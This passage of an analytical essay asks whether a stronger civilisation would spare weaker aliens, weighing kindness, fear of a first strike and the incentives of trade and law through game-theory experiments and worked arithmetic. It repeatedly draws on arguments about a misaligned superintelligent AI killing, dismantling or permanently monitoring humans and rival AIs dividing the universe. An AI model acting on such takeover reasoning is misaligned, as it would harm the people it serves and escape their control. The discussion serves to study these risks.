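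He thinks the answer depends partly on how often three conditions occur together. Members of the species must need help from non-relatives. They must also be too limited to calculate what each interaction is worth to them. And their rise must be too fast for selection to narrow their concern again.

Soares also gives estimates about the wider future, which he warns are rough and unstable. If humans never built a superintelligence, he thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody else would eventually overpower them, made up of 50% for evolved aliens and 30% for an AI that aliens had built and lost control of. He guesses that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with such an AI. He puts the odds that sentience is common among advanced aliens at only one to two or one to three, and he allows a one in four chance that his thinking about this contains huge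 mistakes.

To judge how well aliens would run the future, Soares imagines picking an evolved species at random and giving it everything humans could ever reach. Its members would use all this as they would want to if they knew more and thought faster, an idea Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. Soares expects the result to be much better than an empty universe, and he thinks aliens that are both sentient and sadistic are fairly rare. He suspects the result would also be far better than a future run by an AI with the wrong goals, but far worse than one run by humans, even humans who never built a superintelligence.

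This ranking is weak evidence of whether the aliens would spare anyone. A species could kill everybody on Earth and still be ranked higher for later building a rich and happy civilisation across the galaxies.

### Whether a longer list makes humans more unusual

Yudkowsky's list seems to show that kindness is unlikely because it required so many things to happen, but Christiano thinks it shows nearly the opposite. He argues that nobody has given a reason to believe humans were unusually lucky on each item, and that if ten unrelated things made humans kinder, aliens probably have about ten of their own. When many separate causes each add a little kindness, they tend to average out, so species will differ less in kindness than if it depended on one cause.

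Suppose that there are thirty possible causes of kindness, each of which adds the same small amount. Each occurs in one species in five, independently of the others. Humans have six of them: they trade favours, keep poor accounts, live among allies, feel one another's pain, have had universalist religions, and became powerful quickly. That may look like a remarkable run of luck, but the number of causes in an average species is

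30 × 1/5 = 6

so humans are exactly average. About 96% of species have at least three of the causes, and therefore at least half as much kindness as humans. Only about one species in 800 has none at all.

Humans looked special because whoever wrote the list of causes started from humans and left out the twenty-four that humans lack. An alien philosopher could likewise argue that kindness depends on one of those twenty-four, and that creatures without it, such as humans, are unlikely to be kind.

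The result is very different if kindness requires all six causes at once, as a combination lock requires every digit. The share of species with all six is

(1/5)⁶ = 1 in 15,625

and every further requirement of the same kind makes kindness five times rarer. In that case a longer list really does make humans more unusual.

Averaging fails if the causes are not independent, as does Christiano's argument from untidy minds. If all thirty causes came from living in large groups, only one species in five would be kind.

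| How the causes work, if each occurs in one species in five | Share of species with some kindness |
|---|---|
| One cause is enough, and there is only one | 20% |
| Any of thirty independent causes adds some | 99.9% |
| Thirty causes always occur together | 20% |
| Three independent causes are all necessary | 0.8% |
| Six independent causes are all necessary | 0.006% |

These inputs are invented, so we can't use the table to estimate how common kindness is. But it shows that people who agree on every item in Yudkowsky's list could still disagree widely about aliens if they have different views on how the items combine.

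Some of these causes of kindness surely add together. People felt sorry for suffering strangers before they had universalist religions, and they would probably wince at someone else's injured toe even if they kept perfect track of who owed them what. Christiano is right that causes like these make kindness more likely.

Soares's conditions look more like requirements. If the members of a species never needed help from outside the family, they might have no friendly feelings that poor bookkeeping could extend to others. If each of his three conditions occurs independently in one species in five, all three occur together in 0.8% of species, which is close to the 1% that would not shock him. For the total to reach 5%, each condition would have to occur in about 37% of species.

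But Soares's condition about speed matters only if kindness reduces fitness enough for selection to remove it. The condition no longer applies if a species needs only enough kindness to give up a millionth of its resources. The other two conditions would then occur together in 4% of species. So even if Soares is right about how kindness arises, the small amount that Christiano has in mind should be more common than a larger amount.

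Averaging also doesn't show whom a species would care about, only how much it is likely to care. A species could have ten separate causes of devotion to its own hive and feel nothing for anyone outside it.

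## The view that fear would decide

People who think fear would decide the matter doubt the common assumption in arguments about kindness that the stronger species can safely be kind. They argue that a weak species may become strong. Even if the aliens are peaceful today, humans cannot see into their minds, and aliens who sign a treaty cannot speak for their descendants a thousand years later. Striking while the aliens are helpless may end the danger for good, whereas humans who wait and turn out to be wrong may not get another chance to act.

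Humans could reason this way without hating the aliens or wanting anything they own, and even while being kind in Christiano's sense. People who would give up a millionth of their resources for the aliens would still not spare them if doing so carried a one in a thousand chance of losing everything. The expected loss would be a thousandth of their resources, which is a thousand times more than they were willing to give up.

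### The dark forest

The best-known version of this argument comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008). The argument starts from two axioms: survival is a civilisation's first need, and civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. Growing civilisations must therefore eventually become rivals, however far apart they begin.

Liu adds what he calls the chain of suspicion. Suppose that the humans and the aliens are both peaceful. The humans do not know that the aliens are peaceful. Even if they did, they would not know whether the aliens believed that humans were peaceful, or whether the aliens thought that humans believed the aliens were. Each doubt is a reason to fear an attack. People on Earth can settle such doubts by talking, and their shared biology helps them read one another. Liu thinks civilisations are too distant and too different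 to do the same.

He also argues that technology can advance quickly. Humans went from the first practical steam engines to nuclear weapons in less than 250 years. A species that looks primitive when a fleet sets out may have overtaken the fleet's builders by the time the fleet arrives, so even a weak species can't safely be ignored. Liu concludes that a civilisation should hide and should destroy any other it finds, like an armed hunter in a dark forest who cannot tell what else is out there.

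Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski reach a similar conclusion in their novel *The Killing Star* (1995), but they rely less on scarcity. They assume that any species will put its own survival above that of others, that a species that has come to dominate its planet will be ruthless when it has to be, and that it will expect the same of everyone else. Their other premise is that a spacecraft moving at nearly the speed of light needs no warhead and arrives so soon after its own light that the target has little warning. If one were launched from ten light years away at 99% of the speed of light, people could see the launch only about 37 days before impact.

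Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, calculates how destructive an interstellar craft would be. One tonne moving at half the speed of light has the energy of 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, so two tonnes have about as much as all the world's nuclear weapons. Aliens would need no technology beyond interstellar travel to devastate a species that lived on one planet, possibly through a navigation error. Humans might therefore fear what the aliens could do, whatever they thought the aliens intended.

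The premise about survival is plausible. Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that an alien civilisation would seek to preserve itself and acquire resources whatever its ultimate goals were. But a wish to survive does not settle whether attacking is safer than waiting. A species that could expand into 20 billion galaxies, Ord's figure, would have little reason to worry about scarcity. The argument depends much more on the claims that nobody can resolve the suspicion and that nobody can trace a first strike or retaliate against it.

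### The Hobbesian trap as a game

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes named three main causes of quarrel, which were competition, glory, and diffidence, by which he meant fear of what others may do. The economist Thomas Schelling gave a modern example in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

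Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) turned this situation into a game played for money in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*. Two players each had 500 yen and a button. The first to press paid 100 yen, made the other lose 400, and left the other unable to strike back. If neither pressed within 30 seconds, both kept all their money. If both tried to strike, each had a roughly even chance of being faster and ending with 400 yen rather than 100, so each could expect 250 yen on average.

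| | The other player waits | The other player strikes |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 500 yen | 100 yen |
| You strike | 400 yen | 250 yen |

A player who is sure what the other will do should do the same. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both strike, because neither player can then do better by changing only their own choice. Both players do better if both wait than if both strike, but a player who waits while the other strikes does worst of all. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other whatever the other does.

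If *p* is the chance that the other player will strike, a player who waits can expect 500 − 400*p* yen, and one who strikes can expect 400 − 150*p*. Striking pays better when *p* is above 40%. More generally, if striking costs *c* and being struck costs *D*, striking pays better when

p > 2c ÷ (D + c)

If being struck costs a thousand times as much as striking, a 0.2% chance of attack is enough.

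Two peaceful players can reach this threshold by worrying about each other's fears. Say that Anna is peaceful and thinks there is only a 10% chance that Ben is an aggressor. That alone would not make her strike. But she also thinks that a peaceful Ben has a 35% chance of mistaking her for an aggressor and striking in self-defence. She then puts the total chance that he will strike at

10% + (90% × 35%) = 41.5%

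and she strikes first, although she is 90% sure that Ben means no harm. Ben can follow the same reasoning, so he was right to be afraid of her.

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue that contact between civilisations could lead into this trap. They think that without communication, fear would push both sides towards the risk-dominant strategy, which is the better choice for a player who considers the other equally likely to strike or wait. In the game above, that means striking, since 50% is above the 40% threshold. They conclude that even the location of another civilisation could be dangerous information to spread.

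### What people do when they can strike first

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced this game with higher stakes. Each player had 1,500 yen and could pay 100 to make the other player lose 1,000. Nearly half the players attacked, although nobody could make money by attacking someone who was going to wait.

Some of them might have attacked out of spite, since the attacker ends up richer than the victim. To test this, Simunovic and colleagues ran a version in which only one player had a working button. That player had nothing to fear but could still attack out of spite, and only one of 26 people did. So fear seems to explain most of the attacks in the ordinary game, though with so few people the true rate in the one-sided version could be as high as one in five.

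*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the ordinary game with 176 Japanese students and smaller losses. About 19% struck (30% of the men and 5% of the women). Under the formula above, the chance of attack that would justify striking was different in each of the three experiments.

| Experiment | Loss if struck | Striking pays if the chance of attack is above | Share who struck |
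|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 1,000 yen | 18% | nearly 50% |
| Mifune and colleagues, one against one | 400 yen | 40% | about 40% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 500 yen | 33% | 19% |

In the 2013 experiment, so many people struck that a player could expect to earn more by striking too. Their fear was justified, but only because the other players were also afraid. In the 2017 experiment, most players trusted each other enough that those who waited did better on average. Nearly the same game can therefore lead to either result, depending on what players expect of one another.

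The experimenters also tested whether people fear outsiders more. They sorted players by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, then told them which group their opponent belonged to. In 2013, 32% struck members of the other group and 29% struck members of their own, a difference that could easily be chance. In 2017, the two rates were identical. This is mildly encouraging, but people who prefer different painters differ much less than humans and aliens would.

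Being stronger does not always make people less afraid. In an experiment by Mifune and colleagues, groups of three playing against one person struck about twice as often as single players did against each other. The lone player could still make all three members of the group lose money. The experimenters also suggest that the groups may have wrongly expected someone facing three opponents to panic and strike first.

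Aliens who might become dangerous later are more like the opponents in a game that lasts for many rounds. Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, had pairs of players build up earnings in such a game. In any round, a player could deactivate the other, who would then lose everything earned so far, earn much less in future, and be unable to strike back. They compared four versions of the game and found no pure nastiness, but players strongly feared it from each other. Mutual trust made players much less hostile.

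### When a first strike pays

The buttons in these games always work, and nobody outside the game punishes the attacker. A real attack on another species could fail or provoke revenge. Let *p* be the chance that the aliens will one day attack if humans leave them alone, *L* what humans would lose in such an attack, *c* what humans lose by striking, and *r* the chance that someone retaliates and inflicts the same loss *L*. The cost *c* includes any moral weight that humans give to killing a peaceful species. Striking is then better than waiting when

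pL > c + rL

Suppose *L*, which stands for everything humans have, is 100 points, *p* is 5% and *c* is 1 point. If *r* is 1%, humans can expect to lose 5 points by waiting and 2 by striking, so a purely prudent government would strike. If *r* is 18.5%, the expected loss from striking rises to 19.5 points, so the same government would wait.

The figure of 18.5% comes from Korhonen. He argues that an attacker escapes punishment only if it finds all the essential targets, hits them hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and provokes no other civilisation. If it is 95% sure of each, its chance of being punished is

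1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

At 90% for each, the chance rises to 34%. For comparison, he cites a study that assumed the United States and Russia could deter each other by threatening ten cities. The ten largest American cities hold about 8% of the country's people.

Korhonen gives several reasons to doubt that an attacker could be very confident. He estimates that even if the galaxy held a million civilisations, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart on average. An attacker's information would therefore be at least 400 years old when its weapons arrived, and by then the victims might have settled elsewhere. A species that looked weak might also be bait, set out by a stronger civilisation to expose dangerous neighbours.

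Survivors could also rebuild. At 1% annual growth, 5,000 people would become seven billion in about 1,400 years. Korhonen mistakenly says this would take a little over 700 years, which would require growth of about 2%. Either period is short if the attack was meant to make the attacker safe forever.

Witnesses may matter even if nobody survives the attack, because other civilisations would learn that a neighbour destroys peaceful species and might decide to destroy it first. Korhonen suggests that the most likely witnesses are colonies of the attacker's or the victim's own species. A human colony that watched Earth exterminate harmless aliens would have good reason to wonder about its own safety.

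Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that if humans observed one civilisation nearby, they should infer that many more exist unseen, and that something may be preventing them from attacking one another. If both sides assumed that the other was unlikely to attack, they could avoid the trap. But unseen civilisations might also be hiding because Liu is right, so humans could not tell from their silence which explanation to believe.

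The Cold War is the closest human case. In 1954, as Korhonen recounts, a study group of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed bringing about a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten America. Supporters of preventive war reasoned that if war had some chance of breaking out each year, it would eventually come, and that an early war would be less destructive than a late one.

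Korhonen calls this logic mathematically sound, but it assumes that the danger does not fade. If the chance of war stays at 1% per century, the total chance over 10,000 years is about 63%. If it starts at 1% and halves every century, the total never reaches 2%. Humans who expected to understand the aliens better over time could therefore have good reason to wait.

American leaders rejected the proposal, which suggests that even bitter enemies do not always act on fear. But Soviet retaliation would have killed many Americans, so their restraint may be weak evidence of how humans would treat a species that could not strike back.

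Deterrence can give the aliens in the thought experiment only limited protection. Korhonen argues that a civilisation has no reason to attack if it cannot be harmed, and must fear retaliation if it can. His argument works best when the two species' relative abilities stay about the same. If the aliens are helpless now but may be dangerous in a thousand years, humans have a reason to strike while retaliation is unlikely. If the aliens all live on one planet that humans have studied from orbit for a century, humans might be 99.9% sure of each of his four conditions, and the chance of punishment would fall to 0.4%.

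### Strangers who can talk

Humans would have less reason to attack if they could find out what the aliens wanted. The novelist Orson Scott Card bases a moral scheme on this in *Speaker for the Dead* (1986). "Ramen" are strangers of another species whom humans recognise as people and can talk to. "Varelse" are true aliens, who may be able to think, but humans cannot converse with them and so cannot tell why they act as they do. In Card's novels, humans can live in peace with ramen but may have no choice except war with varelse who endanger them.

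But Card suggests that the distinction depends on the people who draw it. When humans come to see a species as raman, they may have learned to understand it without the species having changed. In his earlier novel *Ender's Game* (1985), humans learn this understanding too late. They exterminate an insect-like species that has already given up its war against them, because it has no way to tell them so.

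Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis give a philosophical reason to expect such failures. They rely on the view that words get their meaning from how speakers use them in a shared setting. Someone can learn an unknown language by pointing at things, trying out words and watching how people respond. Two civilisations that only exchange radio signals cannot do this, so they may never understand each other, however carefully they design their messages.

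Even if humans understood the aliens' words, they still could not be sure the aliens were honest. In the button game, a player who plans to strike earns 400 yen if the other player waits and only 250 if the other strikes too. Peaceful and aggressive players both want their opponent to wait, so both would promise peace. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about stag hunts in 1990. The aliens' promises would be more convincing if humans could check them, for instance by inspecting the aliens' shipyards.

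Conversation can help more with some kinds of fear than others. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) uses ancient Greece to illustrate three sources of conflict. Sparta might have been unsure whether Athens' leaders wanted to dominate the region, which is mistrust. It might have mistaken a rash act by a junior commander for Athenian policy, which is misperception. Or Athens might have built ships to preserve the status quo, wrongly believing that Sparta understood their purpose, which is misunderstanding. Messengers could have cleared up the misperception and the misunderstanding more easily than the mistrust, because they could explain what had happened but could not prove what Athens' leaders wanted.

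Humans who could reach the aliens' planet could judge the aliens' intentions much better than two civilisations exchanging signals could judge each other's. They could live near the aliens, learn their language, and see whether their actions matched their words. Liu's chain of suspicion is therefore most convincing when neither side can visit the other, since humans close enough to attack with confidence would also be close enough to learn about the aliens. Liu's argument could still apply to aliens that humans could not understand even after centuries of study.

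### Guarding a weaker species

In *Hostile?*, an online article from Counterbalance, the theologian Ted Peters predicts that people who met aliens would be on the verge of violence until they were sure the aliens meant no harm. But the aliens he worries about are those who equal or surpass humans. He assumes Earth's military power would keep an inferior species peaceful, so humans would have less need to be sure of its intentions.

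A simulation gives some support to the idea that being weak today may not be enough to protect a species from attack. Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, modelled a strong civilisation deciding whether to attack a weaker one that might overtake it. In their model, attacks arrive instantly, always succeed against a weaker target, and provoke no revenge. A civilisation loses 1 point if another destroys it. They varied how many points it loses by attacking, a number that mainly represents its moral reluctance.

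The strong civilisation always attacked when there was no penalty for doing so. With a penalty of 0.1 points, it never attacked if it knew that the weak civilisation was rational and equally reluctant to attack. But when it thought there was an even chance that the weak civilisation had no such reluctance, it attacked in up to 23% of runs. The margin of error is nearly 25 percentage points, so the exact rate means little. The weak civilisation hid in between 31% and 50% of runs, which would make its intentions still harder to judge.

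A reluctance of 0.1 is also very strong, because it means a civilisation would accept up to a 10% chance of its own destruction to avoid destroying another. A civilisation with a reluctance of a millionth would behave almost exactly like one that did not care at all. If the only choices are to attack or do nothing, the tiny kindness that Christiano describes is too weak to outweigh fear.

But humans could also spare the aliens and keep them under guard. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares rejects this option for an AI that fears people might build a rival to it. He thinks the AI would find it easier to take people apart than to monitor them closely enough to catch every attempt, especially since they would try to outwit the monitoring.

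Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion. Another commenter proposed several AI police for each person and argued that running them would not take many more resources than feeding the people they guarded. The AI would already be using the same secure machines everywhere else.

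One commenter also suggested destroying humanity's technology and leaving the people alive, since eight billion cave dwellers could not soon build a superintelligence, but admitted that most people would die without modern supply chains. Humans who found aliens that had not yet industrialised could avoid these deaths by preventing them from ever developing dangerous machines. The humans would then rule the aliens, perhaps forever, which counts as sparing them only by a loose standard.

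One reader also pointed out that a superintelligence would have more to fear from the machines it built next than from anything people could build. Someone replied that it could have both problems at once. That is true, but the superintelligence would need a system for policing powerful rivals anyway, and it could use part of that system to watch people.

If Christiano's figures are right, guarding the aliens would be safer than killing them, as well as kinder. Guarding them would take less than a trillionth of humanity's resources and leave less than a one in a billion chance of disaster. Killing them would be better only if the chance of retaliation were also below about one in a billion. Even the optimistic estimate of that chance, 0.4% for a species confined to one planet, is four million times higher.

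His figures are guesses, though, and they describe a civilisation far richer than ours. A trillionth of current world output would not pay one guard. The guards' success would also depend on what they had to look for. Accelerating one tonne to half the speed of light takes about 2% of humanity's current annual energy use, so aliens would struggle to hide such a launch from observers in orbit. They could more easily hide a laboratory that was designing a disease or an AI, the kind of threat Soares has in mind.

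So fear gives humans little reason to kill aliens who are thousands of years behind and whom they can watch closely. Fear gives humans a much stronger reason if they have only a few ships in orbit and expect the aliens to catch up within a century.

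## The view that cost, trade and law would decide

People often behave peacefully for reasons other than kindness or fear. A shopkeeper serves customers he dislikes because he wants their money, and a farmer keeps his cattle off a neighbour's field because he would have to pay for the damage. The economist Robin Hanson and others think that different species could live together peacefully for the same reasons. Humans would leave the aliens alone because killing them would use up more resources than it gained, even if the two species shared no values. If this view is right, it applies to other minds more easily than the argument from kindness does, since any mind that wants resources has a reason to consider how much a war would use up.

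### What killing the aliens would bring in

Humans would hardly ever gain by raiding another star for its metals. By Korhonen's figure, the energy of one tonne moving at half the speed of light would cost about 190 billion dollars at five cents per kilowatt-hour, while a tonne of gold sells for well under one billion. Slower ships need far less energy, but at 1% of the speed of light a cargo from ten light years away would take a thousand years to arrive.

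Information travels at the speed of light and takes little energy to send. Living aliens could tell humans about their medicine, their mathematics and a planet where life began separately, and could keep answering new questions. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* lists trade and science among the reasons a strong party might keep a weak one alive.

Distance is a weaker argument against settlement. Settlers would stay and use the aliens' planet, shipping nothing home. They would also have to cross space to reach an empty star, so the journey gives them no particular reason to spare the aliens. Taking an inhabited planet would add only the fighting, and there would be less of that if the aliens were weak.

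Humans with only a few ships would still do better to send them to empty stars first. But if the number of settled stars doubled every 10,000 years, humans would fill a galaxy of 100 billion stars in about 370,000 years, so plentiful territory might only postpone the danger. Soares adds that a sufficiently powerful AI could both mine asteroids and harvest life on Earth. Whether it harvested living things would depend only on whether they yielded more energy than it spent collecting it.

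Yudkowsky makes the same point about sunlight in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He gives the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault as 170 billion dollars. Earth's share of the sun's light, applied to that fortune, comes to about 77 dollars, and Arnault would not give that to just anyone who asked. He could easily afford it, but he would need a reason. Christiano thinks a tiny amount of kindness would be reason enough. Trade could be a reason even for someone with no kindness.

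### A worked example of comparative advantage

A species that was better at everything could still gain from trading with a weaker one. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two parties can both benefit from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, a result known as comparative advantage. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that make hotdogs and buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
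|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Freedonians make both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvanians do. But making one hotdog takes a Freedonian as long as making 2.25 buns, while it takes a Sylvanian only as long as making 1.5. Sylvanians therefore give up fewer buns for each hotdog, and both countries gain if Sylvania trades hotdogs for Freedonian buns at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog.

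Suppose Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, and they trade at two buns per hotdog. Freedonia makes 15 hotdogs and 60 buns, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns, and Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hotdogs.

| | Hours without trade | Hours with trade | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| Sylvania | 50 | 45 | 5 |

If the Freedonians became a thousand times faster at making both hotdogs and buns, they would still give up 2.25 buns for each hotdog, so the same exchange would still help both sides. It would still save the Sylvanians five hours, but it would save the Freedonians only 3.6 seconds. Comparative advantage persists despite an enormous difference in ability, but as that difference grows, the stronger side loses less by ending the same exchange.

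### What the example does not prove

The calculation assumes that the Freedonians can only trade with the Sylvanians or ignore them. A contributor to *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the theorem compares trade only with being left alone, so one side could still do better by killing the other and taking its property. In the original example, trade saves the Freedonians one hour. If Sylvania's land would save them three hours and conquering it would take one, conquest would save them two hours overall. Europeans traded with Native Americans but also took most of their land.

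Yudkowsky thinks the theorem misleads people because it assumes that everyone's labour will go on existing. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but that did not guarantee their work would pay for their hay. Suppose a horse earned its owner ten dollars a day and cost eight to keep. If lorries cut the price of the same work to five dollars, the owner would lose three dollars a day by keeping the horse, even though there was still work for it to do.

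*AGI will not make labor worthless* is more hopeful about people. It argues that humans are far from perfect substitutes for AI systems, so, unlike horses, they can specialise, trade with those systems and find new ways to be useful. A reader asked whether anyone had answered the objection that comparative advantage guarantees people work but not enough to eat. The theorem of comparative advantage does not answer it, because it does not take into account what people need to stay alive.

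It also does not determine who gets the gains from trade, as Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes. If the Freedonians could insist on paying barely more than 1.5 buns per hotdog, they would get almost all of the gains.

Low earnings would be less dangerous to the aliens than to the horses. Horses owned no pasture, so they depended on what their owners would pay for. The aliens feed themselves from their own planet, so if humans offered a bad price, they could refuse to trade and live as they did before. They would need to earn a living from humans only if humans could take the planet or charge them rent. Their survival therefore depends less on how useful they are than on whether humans treat the planet as belonging to the aliens.

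### Why humans do not trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligent AI would trade with humans often say that humans do not trade with ants. Grace (2023), an AI researcher, replies that ants could do many jobs that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chasing away other insects, and carrying glue into small cracks.

She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around three dollars in sugar, and she allows five dollars to tempt the ants away from foraging. Meat ant colonies take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small marsupial), it moves about 70 grams a day. She guesses that fewer crumbs than that fall on the floor of a small cafeteria. The ants could therefore clean the floor for about five dollars a day,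 while light cleaning by people costs around 35 dollars an hour in the United States.

Grace thinks these deals never happen because people cannot tell ants what they want done or promise to pay them for it. Ants may also lack the memory to keep an agreement. If people could tell the ants just that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house at once, both sides would gain, and people would not have to kill them. People gain less by killing the ants, which gets them only some dirt and a few crumbs.

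Humans could make such offers to the aliens in the thought experiment, because the aliens have wants and plans and could explain them. Even aliens with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way, which would save humans the trouble of fighting them. But humans would gain from this agreement only while fighting takes more effort than talking, and it might leave the aliens with very little.

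Soares objects that a strong party can replace its trading partner. He says people keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn the matter in a cow into something more useful, and he expects the number of cows to fall sharply if laboratories learn to grow meat. A sufficiently capable AI would likewise take people apart once it could use their atoms to build a better trading partner, or a drone that did the work and needed no payment. Grace's ants would also be replaced if somebody invented a cheap cleaning robot of the same size.

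Grace accepts that humans might eventually be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to humans, because ants can do things that people can't, but she denies that this has to happen as soon as AI becomes powerful. The aliens would be hardest to replace as a source of knowledge about themselves. Humans could build better factories than the aliens had, but they couldn't recreate several billion years of another planet's history. That protects the aliens for as long as humans are curious about them, though some of what humans want to know would be in records that outlast the aliens.

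### Law between strangers

Whether a species that wants another's land buys it or takes it depends on whether it respects property rights. Hanson (2009) therefore argues in *Prefer Law to Values* that it is more important for powerful strangers to obey a shared law than to share one's values. He asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most would look for a place where they could sell their skills, buy things they liked and not worry about being robbed or killed, rather than look up how people there had answered a survey about values. Someone looking for a place to retire would need even less from the neighbours, mainly respect for his property.

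He thinks humans living among far more capable robots would be like those retired people. They would have few skills to sell, but in a vast, rich economy even a modest income could keep them comfortable. If a small people owned one millionth of an economy, and both the economy and their investments grew a million times larger, they would own as much as the whole economy was once worth. The aliens could likewise live off their planet and its star, if humans recognised these as alien property.

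In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson replies to the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that people could not expect to survive in the long run if a powerful AI cared about scientific progress and was neutral about human existence. Hanson thinks this worry is partly an old fear of strangers. Early humans could keep the peace only with people who looked, talked and acted like them, but their descendants developed trade, contracts, law and treaties. To use these, two peoples need languages that can be translated and some idea of how the other will behave, but they don't need to want the same things.

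Hanson accepts that war and theft still happen. But he denies that the mere possibility of future theft is a good reason for genocide, and he would rather people work on better ways to make commitments and check on one another. This answers part of the argument from future rivals, but only if those ways of checking also work on aliens.

None of this explains why humans would obey a law protecting the aliens if the aliens could not enforce it. Hanson answers that the strong should use the same law to keep the peace among themselves. If the human powers let one of them seize the aliens' star, the others would have to worry that their own stars might be next. By Ord's figures, one star is about a hundred-billionth of the galaxy. If a war among the human powers would destroy 1% of everything they owned, a one in a billion chance of the seizure leading to such a war would be enough to make it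 not worth it.

That protection is weaker when everyone can see a clear line between the strong and the weak. If the rule was that only humans can own property, a human colony could vote to take the aliens' planet without fearing for its own. One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay expects several AIs to divide the universe among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another notes that the colonial powers constantly fought each other, but still expects rival AIs to cooperate well enough to take power from humans.

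Hanson's advice shows that he sees the difficulty. He recommends that the two groups live intermingled, so that many alliances include members of both, and that their institutions make as few formal distinctions between them as possible. The aliens in the thought experiment start in nearly the opposite position, on their own planet, with no human friends or business partners. They would be much safer if humans met them slowly and had time to form financial ties with them.

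A further objection, from a reader of *Prefer Law to Values*, is that fair markets appeared only when people managed to stop those at the top from cheating. If one human government owned every warship, it would not need the law to protect it from equals and could exempt itself whenever it liked, so the aliens would still depend on its values.

### Competition at the frontier

Hanson's earlier paper, *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), models settlers who land at a star, build up resources and launch ships, which he calls seeds, towards stars further out. Hanson assumes that whoever reaches an unclaimed star first keeps it, because he doubts that anybody could enforce property rights against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

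If a colony launches *N* seeds, and settlers must launch *A* seeds for one to survive the journey, each colony founds on average

G = N ÷ A

new colonies. At the very front of the expansion, Hanson shows, *G* must equal one. If it were higher, some colonists could leave a little sooner, with fewer resources and fewer seeds, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front, and others could then overtake them in the same way, until each colony at the front founded only one more.

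Competition can therefore change how settlers behave even if nobody changes their mind. Colonists who stop to negotiate with aliens, or devote any resources to art or comfort, fall behind, and after enough generations everyone at the front descends from colonists who put everything into speed. Hanson describes the same pressure in *The Great Filter*, where colonists who travel too slowly or linger too long become outnumbered. This would happen even if the founders had been devoted to protecting aliens.

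Hanson's model predicts that settlers leave large quiet regions full of unused resources, with a few untouched places like Earth among them. Colonists left behind hurry to catch up with the front instead of taking on slow projects to extract resources, and settlers skip stars where they cannot grow fast enough. The aliens might survive in one of these untouched places because their planet was a poor place to launch ships from.

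How much competition matters depends on how many times settlers stop on the way. Suppose that merciful colonists found 0.1% fewer new colonies in each generation than ruthless ones. If they crossed a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in hops of ten light years, there would be 10,000 generations, and the ratio of merciful to ruthless colonies would shrink to

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 22,000

of what it was at the start. If they sent ships directly to distant stars and needed only two generations, it would shrink by 0.2%. *Space races* answers Hanson along these lines. In its model of long-range settlement there are few generations, and the settlers use limited resources, although competition among them might still push them towards other strategies.

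The disadvantage of 0.1% may also be far too high, since colonists who only avoid inhabited stars lose nothing elsewhere. If one star in a million had intelligent aliens, and avoiding them left the merciful colonists with a millionth fewer new colonies per generation, the ratio would fall by only 1% over the same 10,000 generations. Competition in Hanson's model would quickly remove colonists who wanted to turn every star into a garden, but it would barely affect those who only avoided inhabited stars.

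Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that whether our descendants ravage their surroundings or disturb them as little as possible depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. This fits his views on law. Humans who agreed on rules before they spread out could choose what kind of settlers to send, but they might never get another chance after the ships left.

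### Payment by other civilisations

Humans might spare the aliens because other civilisations would reward them for it. Those civilisations might value the aliens for their own sake, or want to encourage a custom of mercy that would protect them too. They could also punish an attacker, as Korhonen suggests witnesses might.

Soares finds one version of this plausible, in which an AI that had taken over Earth stored scans of people's brains and sold them to aliens. He agrees that aliens might then keep the revived people in something like a zoo. Aliens might do this even if the AI had no such wish, because there could be many alien species and only one of them would have to care. If 1% of species did and the AI met 300 of them, the chance of finding at least one buyer would be

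1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

But the people would have died first, and the buyers would decide how they lived afterwards. In the thought experiment, humans could do the same to the aliens and claim to have preserved them.

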